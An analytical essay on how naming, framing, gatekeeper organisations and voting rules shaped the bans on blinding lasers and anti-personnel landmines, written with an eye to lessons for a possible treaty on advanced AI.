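# How names and framing in advocacy campaigns shaped arms control, and what that implies for an AI treaty

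## How campaigns get weapons banned: the basic ideas

Humanitarian disarmament means banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people. In most Cold War arms control, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over missiles to keep a military balance. Since the 1990s, coalitions of charities and mostly small or middle-sized states have won bans on blinding lasers (1995), anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), often without the support of the main military powers. Since 2013 a similar coalition has sought, but not yet won, a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Anyone who hopes for a treaty on advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or beyond the level of today's strongest models, has reason to ask why the successful campaigns succeeded.

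### Two principles in the law of war

Campaigners could build on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which contains two principles on which bans have rested. The principle of distinction requires armies to tell civilians from combatants and attack only combatants, so a weapon is suspect if nobody can aim it at a military target or contain its effects. The principle of unnecessary suffering protects combatants by ruling out weapons that injure them more cruelly than the military purpose requires.

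Both principles appear in the full title of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which covers weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The bans on landmines and cluster munitions rest on distinction, and the ban on blinding lasers rests on unnecessary suffering. A campaign that relies on distinction needs evidence of who the weapon hurts, often long after the fighting ends, while one that relies on unnecessary suffering needs doctors who can describe the wounds it causes.

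Neither principle settles much on its own. An army can nearly always describe a lawful use for a weapon, such as laying mines in a fenced and marked field. And the more useful a weapon is, the harder it is to call the suffering it causes "unnecessary". So someone has to persuade governments that the problem is the weapon itself rather than careless soldiers.

### Label, framing, grafting and stigma

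Much of that persuasion depends on words. A *label* is the short name a campaign gives its target, such as "killer robots" for autonomous weapons. *Framing* is broader and means presenting an issue so that one feature decides how people judge the whole. Armies had long thought of landmines as defensive equipment for guarding borders, but campaigners presented them as weapons that blow off farmers' legs.

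The standard account comes from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They observe that a new norm always competes with existing ones, so activists try to link it to something people already accept. Their best example comes from outside arms control. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, since many societies value male circumcision. They had more success when they called the practice "mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women. They had adopted a harsher label and tied their cause to established human rights at the same time, so the case does not establish which change mattered more, though it is often cited as proof of what a name can do.

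*Grafting* means tying a new prohibition to one people already accept. A much older ban on poison strengthened the ban on chemical weapons, and landmine campaigners in turn likened mines to weapons of mass destruction.

*Stigma* is a shared view that a weapon is unacceptable, so that even states that have signed no treaty against it suffer consequences for using it. Because stigma is hard to observe directly, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for attempts to justify the weapon. In the 1990s, for example, American officials went out of their way to explain why they had to keep landmines in Korea, which they would have had no reason to do if nobody questioned the practice. This is a sensible test of whether a stigma exists but a poor test of how strong it is, because the United States still kept the mines there.

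### How a norm spreads

In this literature, a norm is a standard of proper behaviour for a certain kind of actor, here states. Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages, each driven by different people and motives.

In the first stage, *emergence*, committed individuals and organisations try to persuade governments one by one. The model is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. Such people act largely out of empathy or conviction, and they need an organisation to work from. They usually also need to get the norm written into specific international rules that define what counts as a violation.

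If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a *cascade* begins. More governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because other governments have. They want to look legitimate, to belong, and to be well thought of. Early adopters and campaigners add pressure by praising those who join and embarrassing those who hold out.

The last stage is *internalisation*, when the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop arguing about it. Few officers today debate whether to spare medical staff. Much of this happens through professional training, and the Red Cross has long helped states teach the rules of war to their soldiers.

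Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, and say that third should include some "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For a landmine ban, that excludes countries that neither make nor use landmines. France and Britain were critical because they made them, and both came to support the ban in mid-1997. About sixty states supported it by May of that year, and 122 signed the treaty in December. The cascade continued even though the United States refused to sign. Women's suffrage followed a similar pattern, with twenty states adopting it in the eighty-two years to 1930 and about forty-eight more in the next twenty.

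The "one third" figure deserves some caution. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict where it will. Researchers find the threshold by looking back at norms that spread, and many norms never do. The landmine evidence was also very recent. Their article appeared in September 1998, before the treaty had entered into force, so the cascade they had seen was in signatures.

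In earlier work, Sikkink and Margaret Keck argued that campaigns do well when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Landmines fit this description well, since a person steps on one and loses a leg. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, rejected this type of explanation. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others, yet for a long time they alone attracted such a prohibition. If he is right, campaigners cannot rely on a weapon's horror being obvious and have to establish it through argument and precedent.

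### Gatekeepers

Before a campaign can persuade governments, somebody has to decide to run it. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, started from the fact that for every weapon campaigners have got banned since the early 1990s, there is at least one comparable weapon they have not campaigned against. Campaigns formed against landmines and blinding lasers, but when she wrote, there was no serious campaign against autonomous weapons or depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells.

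She attributes this to a few well-connected organisations that act as gatekeepers. When Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross takes up a weapon, smaller groups, donors and diplomats follow. When they decline, the issue tends to stall, however devoted its first advocates are. In a post about the article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (2011), Carpenter made the strong claim that relations among advocacy groups shape the global agenda as much as relations between those groups and states do.

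She based her later work on search results about human security issues and on conversations with senior people in the leading organisations, according to The Observer's *Researcher explores relative prominence of global policy issues*, a report on a lecture she gave. One of her cases was a small Washington group that wanted compensation for civilians harmed in war. The large organisations were wary. The group recast its demand as one for protecting civilians, changed its goals considerably, and then found support. Framing matters here too, but its audience is a handful of professionals rather than the public.

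Gatekeepers have limited money and reputations to protect, so they presumably prefer causes they expect to win. If so, a cause that gets their support was already more likely to succeed, and the support explains only part of its success. Carpenter claimed only that network effects count "alongside other factors". Her account does fit what happened next with autonomous weapons. Advocates had raised the issue for years with little response, but a campaign formed within months of Human Rights Watch calling for a ban in 2012.

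### The CCW and the way around it

Once an issue has backing, it needs a forum, and for conventional weapons the usual one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols. There are five so far. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any member may propose another. The convention had 128 states parties by November 2026 (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), including the United States, Russia and China.

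Forums such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal by objecting, without winning an argument or finding allies. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) reports that twenty countries wanted the CCW to review its rules on incendiary weapons, but Russia and Cuba blocked even informal consultations on the subject. Human Rights Watch takes a side in these disputes, but there is no doubt that the consensus rule lets a single government block a proposal.

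The veto extends to procedure and to single words. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other members agreed to restrict observers, so the whole meeting was held informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

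The consensus rule is more a habit than a law. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The conference's rules require members to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the convention, and members have read that as consensus ever since. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that a failure to decide creates no rule and that the conference could choose another procedure. In the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), the members put on record that "no decisions have been taken by vote". Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority instead, but the members have kept the consensus rule, which gives each of them a veto.

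The case for consensus is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Rosert concedes that states are more likely to obey rules they all accepted, and that opponents of a ban can slowly change their positions when they sit in the same room as its advocates. A protocol also binds only the states that join it, so a majority that outvoted Russia or the United States on a text still could not make either country join.

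The alternative is a *stand-alone process*, in which states that already accept the aim hold talks outside the standing UN forums. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the Ottawa process, and supporters of the cluster munitions ban did it a decade later in the Oslo process. In Ottawa, governments that endorsed a ban had full rights and the rest could observe. Delegates still sought consensus, but if they failed they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The nuclear ban instead came from talks that the UN General Assembly set up, where no state had a veto either. The drawback of a stand-alone process is that the states most attached to the weapon can stay away.

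### Three kinds of success

People who say that a campaign "worked" may mean that it got its issue onto the agenda, that it got a treaty, or that it changed what armies do. Any of these can happen without the others. Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda since 2014, but there is no treaty. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would follow almost all of the ban. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this shift to decades of argument that American officials could not escape. A treaty can also fill up with countries that never had the weapon, so that no arsenal shrinks.

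Meeting agendas and press coverage can show that a label caught on, and signatures show that governments accepted a text, but only records of production, stockpiles and use can show a change in conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguished the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Other explanations

Names and framing may have mattered less than campaigners think. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and listed the possibility of reframing as one of several ingredients of success, along with uncertainty among policymakers, money and well-placed partners. Three rival explanations go further and could mean that framing had little effect.

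One explanation for weapons bans is that governments gave up weapons they did not much need. If so, bans should not cover weapons that armies value highly, and states should abandon the bans when a serious war threatens. This is hard to test because campaigners also argue about a weapon's military value. Opponents of landmines published studies claiming that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, so a low estimate of a weapon's military value may be a result of the campaign.

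Another explanation is the end of the Cold War, which eased the rivalry between the great powers and let governments think about the safety of people as well as borders. This fits the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons and the 1997 ban on landmines well. It fits the 2008 ban on cluster munitions less well, and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons much less well, because relations between Russia and the West had soured by 2017.

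The last idea is that the voting rules decided the result. The best evidence is landmines and cluster munitions. In both cases the CCW could not agree on a ban, and a process without a veto produced one soon afterwards. Blinding lasers are harder to explain this way, because governments banned them inside the CCW, by consensus, when any member could have blocked the ban.

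## Blinding lasers: banned in 1995 before wide use

Governments banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had put them into general service. A laser needs little power to blind someone because the eye focuses the beam on the retina. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) estimates that this makes the beam about 100,000 times more intense, so a beam that would not harm skin can destroy the centre of a person's sight. Binoculars and gun sights gather more light and make the injury worse. By the 1990s armies also relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they did not want to give those up, so anyone who wanted a ban had to single out one use of the technology.

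### From "future weapons" to "blinding weapons"

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Government experts then discussed anti-personnel lasers at Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, under the heading of "future weapons". They had little information, and *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) records that some doubted anyone would build such weapons soon. The subject was dropped, and the 1980 convention contained no rule on lasers.

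Sweden and Switzerland revived the issue in 1986 at an international Red Cross conference. Their draft resolution would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people because of the unnecessary suffering this would cause. The fullest account of what followed is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations. She writes that a few governments interested in the weapon objected, and most of the others thought it was science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the UN that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

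The Red Cross responded by collecting evidence, and held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At the first, laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether such weapons were likely to be made in large numbers and whether they would really blind people. A smaller group studied the lasers and the eye injuries in detail in 1990. Later that year, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban had argued that blindness was no worse. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries met in a personal capacity to discuss the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules prohibited blinding, but most people at the meeting favoured a new CCW protocol.

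The meetings had been about "battlefield laser weapons", but the Red Cross published the proceedings in 1993 as *Blinding Weapons*, a title that described the injury rather than a technology armies valued. People who made or bought the devices preferred other words. The US Army called its rifle-mounted model the Laser Countermeasure System, and the Chinese arms company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber". It is hard to say how much difference the new name made by itself, since the Red Cross was also pressing its medical evidence on governments at the time.

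### The case against blinding

The legal argument centered on unnecessary suffering. Peters cites an estimate that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while soldiers blinded by lasers never do. Doctors cannot repair the retina, and no artificial eye restores sight. If the purpose of wounding an enemy is to put him out of action for the rest of the war, blinding him for life does more harm than necessary.

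Many officials were unmoved. Doswald-Beck found that they readily accepted a duty to spare civilians but struggled with limits on what an army may do to enemy soldiers during combat. Lasers also looked better than most weapons because they were neither indiscriminate nor lethal.

People already feared blindness, so the campaign had less to explain. In September 1994 the Red Cross issued an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a picture of gas-blinded soldiers from the First World War on the cover. This was an example of grafting because it linked a little-seen weapon to poison gas, which nearly everyone condemned. Campaigns for preventive bans have no victims yet to show, and the picture solved this problem by showing victims of gas.

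Campaigners also pointed to the cost of caring for blinded veterans. At the 1989 meeting the lawyer Christopher Greenwood said that this burden on society seemed to fall outside the legal idea of injury, though governments could take it into account when they made new law. Campaigners warned as well that the weapon would spread. The Red Cross told governments that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The American model cost at least $85,000, so the Red Cross was forecasting prices in a market that did not yet exist.

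The standard objection to a ban was that blinding is better than killing. In a 1988 memorandum, US Army lawyers called laser injuries "more humane" than those from comparable weapons, and added that lasting wounds are commonplace in war. Campaigners replied that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so most soldiers blinded by a laser would otherwise have been wounded rather than killed, and many would have recovered. Human Rights Watch added that lasers would save few lives anyway, because soldiers would probably shoot the people they had just blinded. It also found the objection odd coming from officials who insisted that their lasers were not meant to blind anyone.

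The casualty figures are the best of these replies because they answer the objection by its own standard. The prediction that soldiers would shoot the people they blinded is plausible, but it weakens the argument about cost, since killing most of them would leave fewer blind veterans to look after.

### How the United States changed sides

By January 1995 twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton told three members of Congress who wanted a ban that talks on lasers might distract from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the same three members were leading the effort against landmines.

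That spring Norinco offered its laser for sale at an arms fair, advertising in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to ask for a policy against deliberate blinding.

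On 31 August the Pentagon awarded a $16.8 million contract for the Laser Countermeasure System, but the next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen the words to spare every existing programme. Army lawyers had already argued that a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not cover the new system, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices. The Pentagon nevertheless cancelled the system on 5 October, during the talks in Vienna.

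According to Doswald-Beck, the Human Rights Watch report and the press comment and Red Cross lobbying that followed prompted the Pentagon's review. She and Peters both worked for organisations that had sought the ban, so they may give campaigners too much credit. Arkin also describes doubts inside the armed forces. When three experimental lasers went to Somalia in early 1995, the American commander there, Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle people with them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. American forces also had something to gain from a ban. Marine Corps planners feared that enemy lasers would blind marines looking through binoculars, and a Chinese company was now selling such a laser.

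The United States got much of the text it wanted in return for its support. Most governments would have accepted a plain rule against blinding as a method of warfare. The Americans and the British objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Germany answered that governments should worry more about their soldiers being blinded than about their being prosecuted. The objectors prevailed, and the general rule became only a requirement that states take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, including by training their troops. Late in the talks, a small group of delegations also added an exemption for lasers used against optical equipment.

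### What the protocol bans

The first article of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Blinding need only be "one of their combat functions". France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let any weapon with a second purpose escape the ban. The Americans said they meant something broader, and the Red Cross persuaded the delegates to make that explicit by adding the phrase about combat functions.

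States may not use blinding lasers or transfer them to anyone. States may still make them, because four governments opposed a ban on production and the chairman thought it would require intrusive inspections. The ban also does not cover accidental blinding by a rangefinder or the deliberate use of a laser to burn out a camera or thermal sight.

The protocol is difficult to apply to binoculars because a laser aimed at them can pass through and blind the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury "incidental", so the exemption for optical equipment does not apply. Arkin reads the protocol as protecting only the naked eye. Her reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but his is closer to the wording, since the first article does not cover a weapon designed only to blind people through magnifying lenses.

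In a November 1995 memorandum, the Army's lawyers offered a still narrower reading, claiming that governments had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected the interpretation the following May.

A longer-lasting problem was the "dazzler", a laser meant to blind only for a moment. Any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998), published as the protocol was about to enter into force, that armies could easily use weapons "labeled as dazzlers" to blind people deliberately. The campaign's label made the weapon easy to condemn, but it also tied the ban to the weapon's stated purpose, which a manufacturer can change. Drollette (2014) reports that research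 on laser weapons continued under other names.

When the protocol entered into force in July 1998, a Red Cross press release, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield. That is nearly right, although British warships had carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written in 2015 to support a ban on autonomous weapons, states that nobody has since produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, including states outside the protocol. It suggests that stigma "may have contributed". The caution is justified, because the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons before the ban without bringing one fully into service, so some of the restraint may be due to technical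 difficulty.

### Why nobody blocked it

Several CCW members had laser programmes, but none vetoed the ban, probably mainly because it was narrow. Governments had prototypes but no stockpiles to destroy or established tactics to rewrite, and they could keep all the lasers they used for aiming and measuring. The same conference failed to reach the consensus it needed on landmines, which armies already owned in huge numbers.

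The expert meetings seem to have mattered most for governments that had no strong view. When the subject came up in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke approved of a ban, though eight years earlier most delegates had thought the weapon imaginary. Familiarity with the injury must have helped, since even officials who doubted the lasers would ever work knew that blindness is terrible. But the experts did not persuade the United States, which still opposed a ban nearly four years after their meetings ended in 1991.

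There was little public campaigning against blinding lasers. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, mentions international media campaigns around the conference. These were about landmines, but the laser campaign benefited from them. The European Parliament, the Organization of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union all endorsed the laser ban in resolutions that dealt with mines. Governments had also called the conference to deal with mines, and a new protocol was possible only because Sweden had insisted on leaving room for one.

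The strongest rival explanation is that the weapon had little military value. Perry found little support for it among senior officers, and lasers need a direct line of sight and often don't show the gunner whether he has hit anything. But the Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the rifle-mounted version, so some people thought it was useful. Low military value also cannot explain why the United States opposed a protocol in January 1995 but supported one in September, because the weapon did not become less useful in between. During those months, the Chinese laser went on sale, Human Rights Watch exposed the American programmes, and Congress began to ask about them.

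## Landmines: the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty

Governments gave up blinding lasers before their armies had come to rely on them, but almost every army already owned landmines, which made them harder to ban. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge, buried or left on the ground, that goes off when a person steps on it or comes close. Armies laid these mines to guard positions, slow attackers and push them towards ground that the defenders' guns covered. Few people thought this was shameful. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, writes that as late as 1994 every government still regarded mines as legal. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning them.

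Mines had become more dangerous to civilians in the meantime. From the Vietnam War onwards, guerrillas and badly trained armies laid them in fields and on paths, usually without maps. Afghan guerrillas mined farmland to empty areas that might support their opponents, and Serb and Croat forces in Bosnia used mines to stop refugees coming home. But this change in how armies fought does not explain the timing of the ban. Governments made no serious move to prohibit mines in the 1980s, even though Soviet troops laid huge numbers of them in Afghanistan and Cambodia was heavily mined.

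### Evidence from hospitals

The best-known explanation comes from Richard Price, the scholar of the chemical weapons taboo. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), he argued that campaigners changed how governments saw landmines by gathering evidence of the harm, building a network to spread that evidence, grafting the new prohibition onto older ones, and then making governments justify keeping the weapon.

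The evidence against landmines came from people who treated the wounded. Red Cross hospitals found that 100 mine injuries required about 103 units of blood, compared with 45 for 100 war wounds of all kinds. Many mines are built to maim rather than kill, on the theory that a wounded soldier takes up more of his army's resources than a dead one, so survivors often needed amputations and long hospital stays. A 1991 study found more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people. Some of the harm had gone unseen during the Cold War because aid workers could not reach many of the worst-mined areas.

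The evidence also indicated that mines, unlike shells and bombs, go on killing after the soldiers have gone home. For this reason Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, called the mine "the eternal sentry" in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. She argued that an army might have a good reason to lay a mine on the day of a battle, but that the mine remains deadly after that reason is gone.

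### The coalition

In October 1992 six organisations issued a joint call for a ban and founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They were Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. By 1997 the campaign had more than a thousand member organisations.

The members did different jobs. Medical and mine-clearance groups could describe what mines did because they dealt with the results every day. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights turned this evidence into reports and legal arguments. The Vietnam veterans lobbied Washington, where their main ally was Senator Patrick Leahy, who had met children disabled by mines in Central America. Congress passed his ban on American mine exports in 1992, the Senate extended it the next year by 100 votes to none,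 and other countries copied it. The Red Cross remained outside the coalition but ran its own campaign for a ban on mines.

National campaigns adapted the message to their own countries. A Japanese aid group sold more than 200,000 copies of a picture book called *Give Me Not Land Mines, but Flowers* (Florini 1998, *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society*). In South Africa, campaigners knew many of the new ministers from the struggle against apartheid, and the government banned mines outright in February 1997. Its defence minister told Rutherford that Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general who commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, had influenced the decision. In April 1996, Schwarzkopf and fourteen other retired officers had signed a full-page letter in the *New York Times* supporting a ban.

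Governments that supported the campaign took steps that charities could not. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. Canada put campaigners on its delegations to the CCW talks and later called the conference that began the treaty process. Austria drafted the treaty, and Norway hosted the final negotiations.

Princess Diana drew attention to the campaign in January 1997, when she visited Angola with the British Red Cross and the Halo Trust, a mine-clearance charity, and called for a ban. This contradicted British policy, and one official called her a "loose cannon". Rutherford gives her much of the credit for Britain's change of position later that year, but the Labour Party, which had promised a ban in its election platform, had also won power in May. Her influence is easier to see after the election. The new government at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances,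 but dropped it after she and British charities pressed for a complete ban. She died on 31 August, the day before the final negotiations opened, and the campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn. Both events brought publicity, but 97 governments had already committed to a treaty in June.

### Borrowed stigma and a reversed burden of proof

Campaigners tied the ban to two older sets of rules. They compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, estimating that mines had killed and maimed more people than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons combined. The comparison was effective publicity but a weak argument, because rifles have also killed and maimed far more people than those weapons.

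The campaigners also appealed to international humanitarian law, arguing that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, answered that no shell, bomb or missile can do that either. He had a point, but a gunner can at least look at the target before firing. Someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it in five years, and so cannot weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians, as the law requires. Sherman conceded that this "time factor" led to many civilian casualties after wars ended.

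Rutherford records that the international campaign never denied that mines could be useful in some situations, and asked only whether that use justified the loss of lives and limbs. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to defend them on humanitarian grounds. Hardly any disputed the suffering. They expressed sympathy for the victims and defended the weapon in the same speech, which Rutherford calls incoherent. That is a little unfair, since a government can consistently think that other people's mines are the problem, but this position is awkward to defend in public. In September 1997 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, complained that press coverage made the United States look largely responsible for the tragedy.

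The campaign achieved all this without giving the weapon a new name. "Landmine" was already an ordinary word, and campaigners changed what people pictured when they heard it. But the more technical word "anti-personnel" mattered because it set the limits of the ban. Stephen Goose of the American campaign said that anti-tank mines endangered civilians in much the same way. Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reports that many governments would have walked out if the treaty had covered anti-tank mines, so the drafters excluded them.

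### How accurate were the figures?

The campaign's estimates of the number of mines in the ground were often far too high. Rutherford is a credible witness because he was on the campaign's side. He had lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and helped to found a survivors' organisation. He reports that an early estimate of 35 million for Afghanistan later fell to 10 million, "a conveniently round figure". Even the lower number would have required Soviet troops to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross mine-clearer calculated that the figure for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines arriving every day for twenty years. After the Gulf War, the first estimate for mines laid by Iraqi forces was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million.

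Some of these numbers came from outside the campaign. A UN mine-clearance expert suggested that there might be more than 200 million mines worldwide. The US State Department estimated 80 to 110 million in 1994, then cut this to between 59 and 69 million in 1998. Journalists repeated the figures without checking them, and serious challenges came only in the last months before the treaty was signed. Finland questioned the statistics at the final conference, but most governments had made up their minds by then.

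Better figures probably would not have changed the outcome. The number of mines is a poor measure of harm, since a farmer who suspects there is one mine in a field will avoid the whole field. The exaggeration probably did more damage to plans for clearing mines, because it made the job look almost hopeless. The UN expert thought the job would need a fiftyfold increase in clearance capacity, at more than a billion dollars a year.

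The claim that most victims were civilians has held up better, but some who repeated it exaggerated it. Campaigners said that mines killed or injured more than 26,000 people a year, about 80 per cent of them civilians. Florini wrote that the "vast majority" were women and children. The treaty's preamble refers to "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* misquoted this as "mostly innocent and defenceless children", although it printed the correct text further down the same page.

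These claims are not equivalent. Men also farm, herd animals and collect firewood, so most victims could be civilians without most being women or children. The campaign's own monitoring later found that most casualties were civilians and most were men and boys. The 80 per cent figure also deserves caution. In *Lives and Statistics* (2010), Adam Roberts argued that a similar and often repeated claim, that 90 per cent of war victims are civilians, has no sound basis. But he was writing about war deaths in general, and mines, unlike most weapons, keep injuring people after the soldiers have left. Even Sherman and Mike Croll, a historian of landmines who thought the ban unlikely to help, accepted that many of the victims were civilians.

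### Why the 1995–1996 talks produced so little

The campaign first sought stronger rules through the CCW, whose existing protocol on mines dated from 1980. CCW members met in Vienna in September 1995, failed to agree, and finished in Geneva the following May. Campaigners gave journalists a list of "good guys" to pressure the rest. But the United States, Russia, China and India said they needed mines and would discuss only restrictions, and any of them could block a ban. According to Wurst, only four states supported wording that called for a complete ban.

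Delegates spent much of their time on technical specifications instead. The revised protocol distinguished "dumb" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, from "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. It restricted dumb mines and left smart ones almost untouched. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so a government could claim that its mine had another main purpose. Britain had already reclassified one of its models as "a runway denial mine", an example, like laser "dazzlers", of armies as well as campaigners using labels.

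The protocol's one advantage over the later treaty was that Russia, China and Pakistan accepted it. It extended the rules to civil wars and put some limits on exports, which was more than those countries would accept anywhere else.

### The Ottawa process

In October 1996 Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that might support a ban. The organisers expected about 25 governments, and 75 came. At the end the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return in 14 months to sign a treaty. This was a risk, as he later acknowledged, because nobody had yet negotiated a text. The deadline gave campaigners a date to work towards and left opponents little time to organise. Support then grew from about 50 governments to more than 100, according to a brochure by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

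Delegates discussed Austria's drafts in Vienna in February 1997 and ways of checking compliance in Bonn in April. In June, 153 governments attended a meeting in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration promising to conclude a ban by the end of the year. The final negotiations took place in Oslo from 1 to 19 September.

Ninety governments came to Oslo as full participants, and 32 others, including Russia and India, chose to observe. Under the two-thirds rule, a government that wanted an exception needed about sixty participants on its side. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that the participants never voted. The South African chairman, Jacob Selebi, could judge where the majority stood and move on, because everyone knew a vote was possible.

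The talks were friendlier than most arms control negotiations, but the participants still proposed at least 57 amendments. They disagreed among themselves most about verification. Germany wanted real checks on compliance, while Mexico at first wanted none. They settled on fact-finding missions that a majority of members could send to a suspected violator. The drafters replaced the word "inspected" with "requested" to make this sound less hostile. One negotiator told Wurst that a few hundred hidden mines would hardly affect the humanitarian problem, so the treaty did not need the strict inspections of a nuclear test ban. The humanitarian framing therefore made weak verification easier to defend, but this reasoning depended on small violations doing limited harm.

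The United States and Russia wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament instead. This Geneva body had 61 members and worked by consensus, and in 1997 it could not agree on an agenda. When it appointed a coordinator to explore possible talks on mines, the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus. Mexico, which supported a ban, blocked an attempt to put mines on the agenda. Supporters of the ban complained about vetoes in another forum, but sources close to Canada told Velin that this deadlock suited the Canadians, at least until the Oslo text was ready.

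### Who supported the treaty and who opposed it

Velin and the Arms Control Association both published lists of where governments stood after Oslo. The table combines these lists with the government statements reprinted in Velin's article.

| Position in September 1997 | States named |
|---|---|
| Expected to sign | Angola, Austria, Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Britain, Cambodia, Canada, Croatia, Denmark, El Salvador, Ethiopia, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Mauritius, Mozambique, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, Sudan, Switzerland |
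| Took part in Oslo but undecided or reluctant | Australia, Japan, Kuwait, Spain, Venezuela |
| Expected to stay out, at least at first | China, Egypt, Finland, Greece, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Syria, Turkey, United States, Yugoslavia |

The first row is far from complete, since roughly a hundred governments had said they would sign. Japan, Spain and Greece eventually signed as well, leaving the United States and Turkey as the only NATO members that had not. Nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own, though others were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. The states staying out had more than half the world's population, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*.

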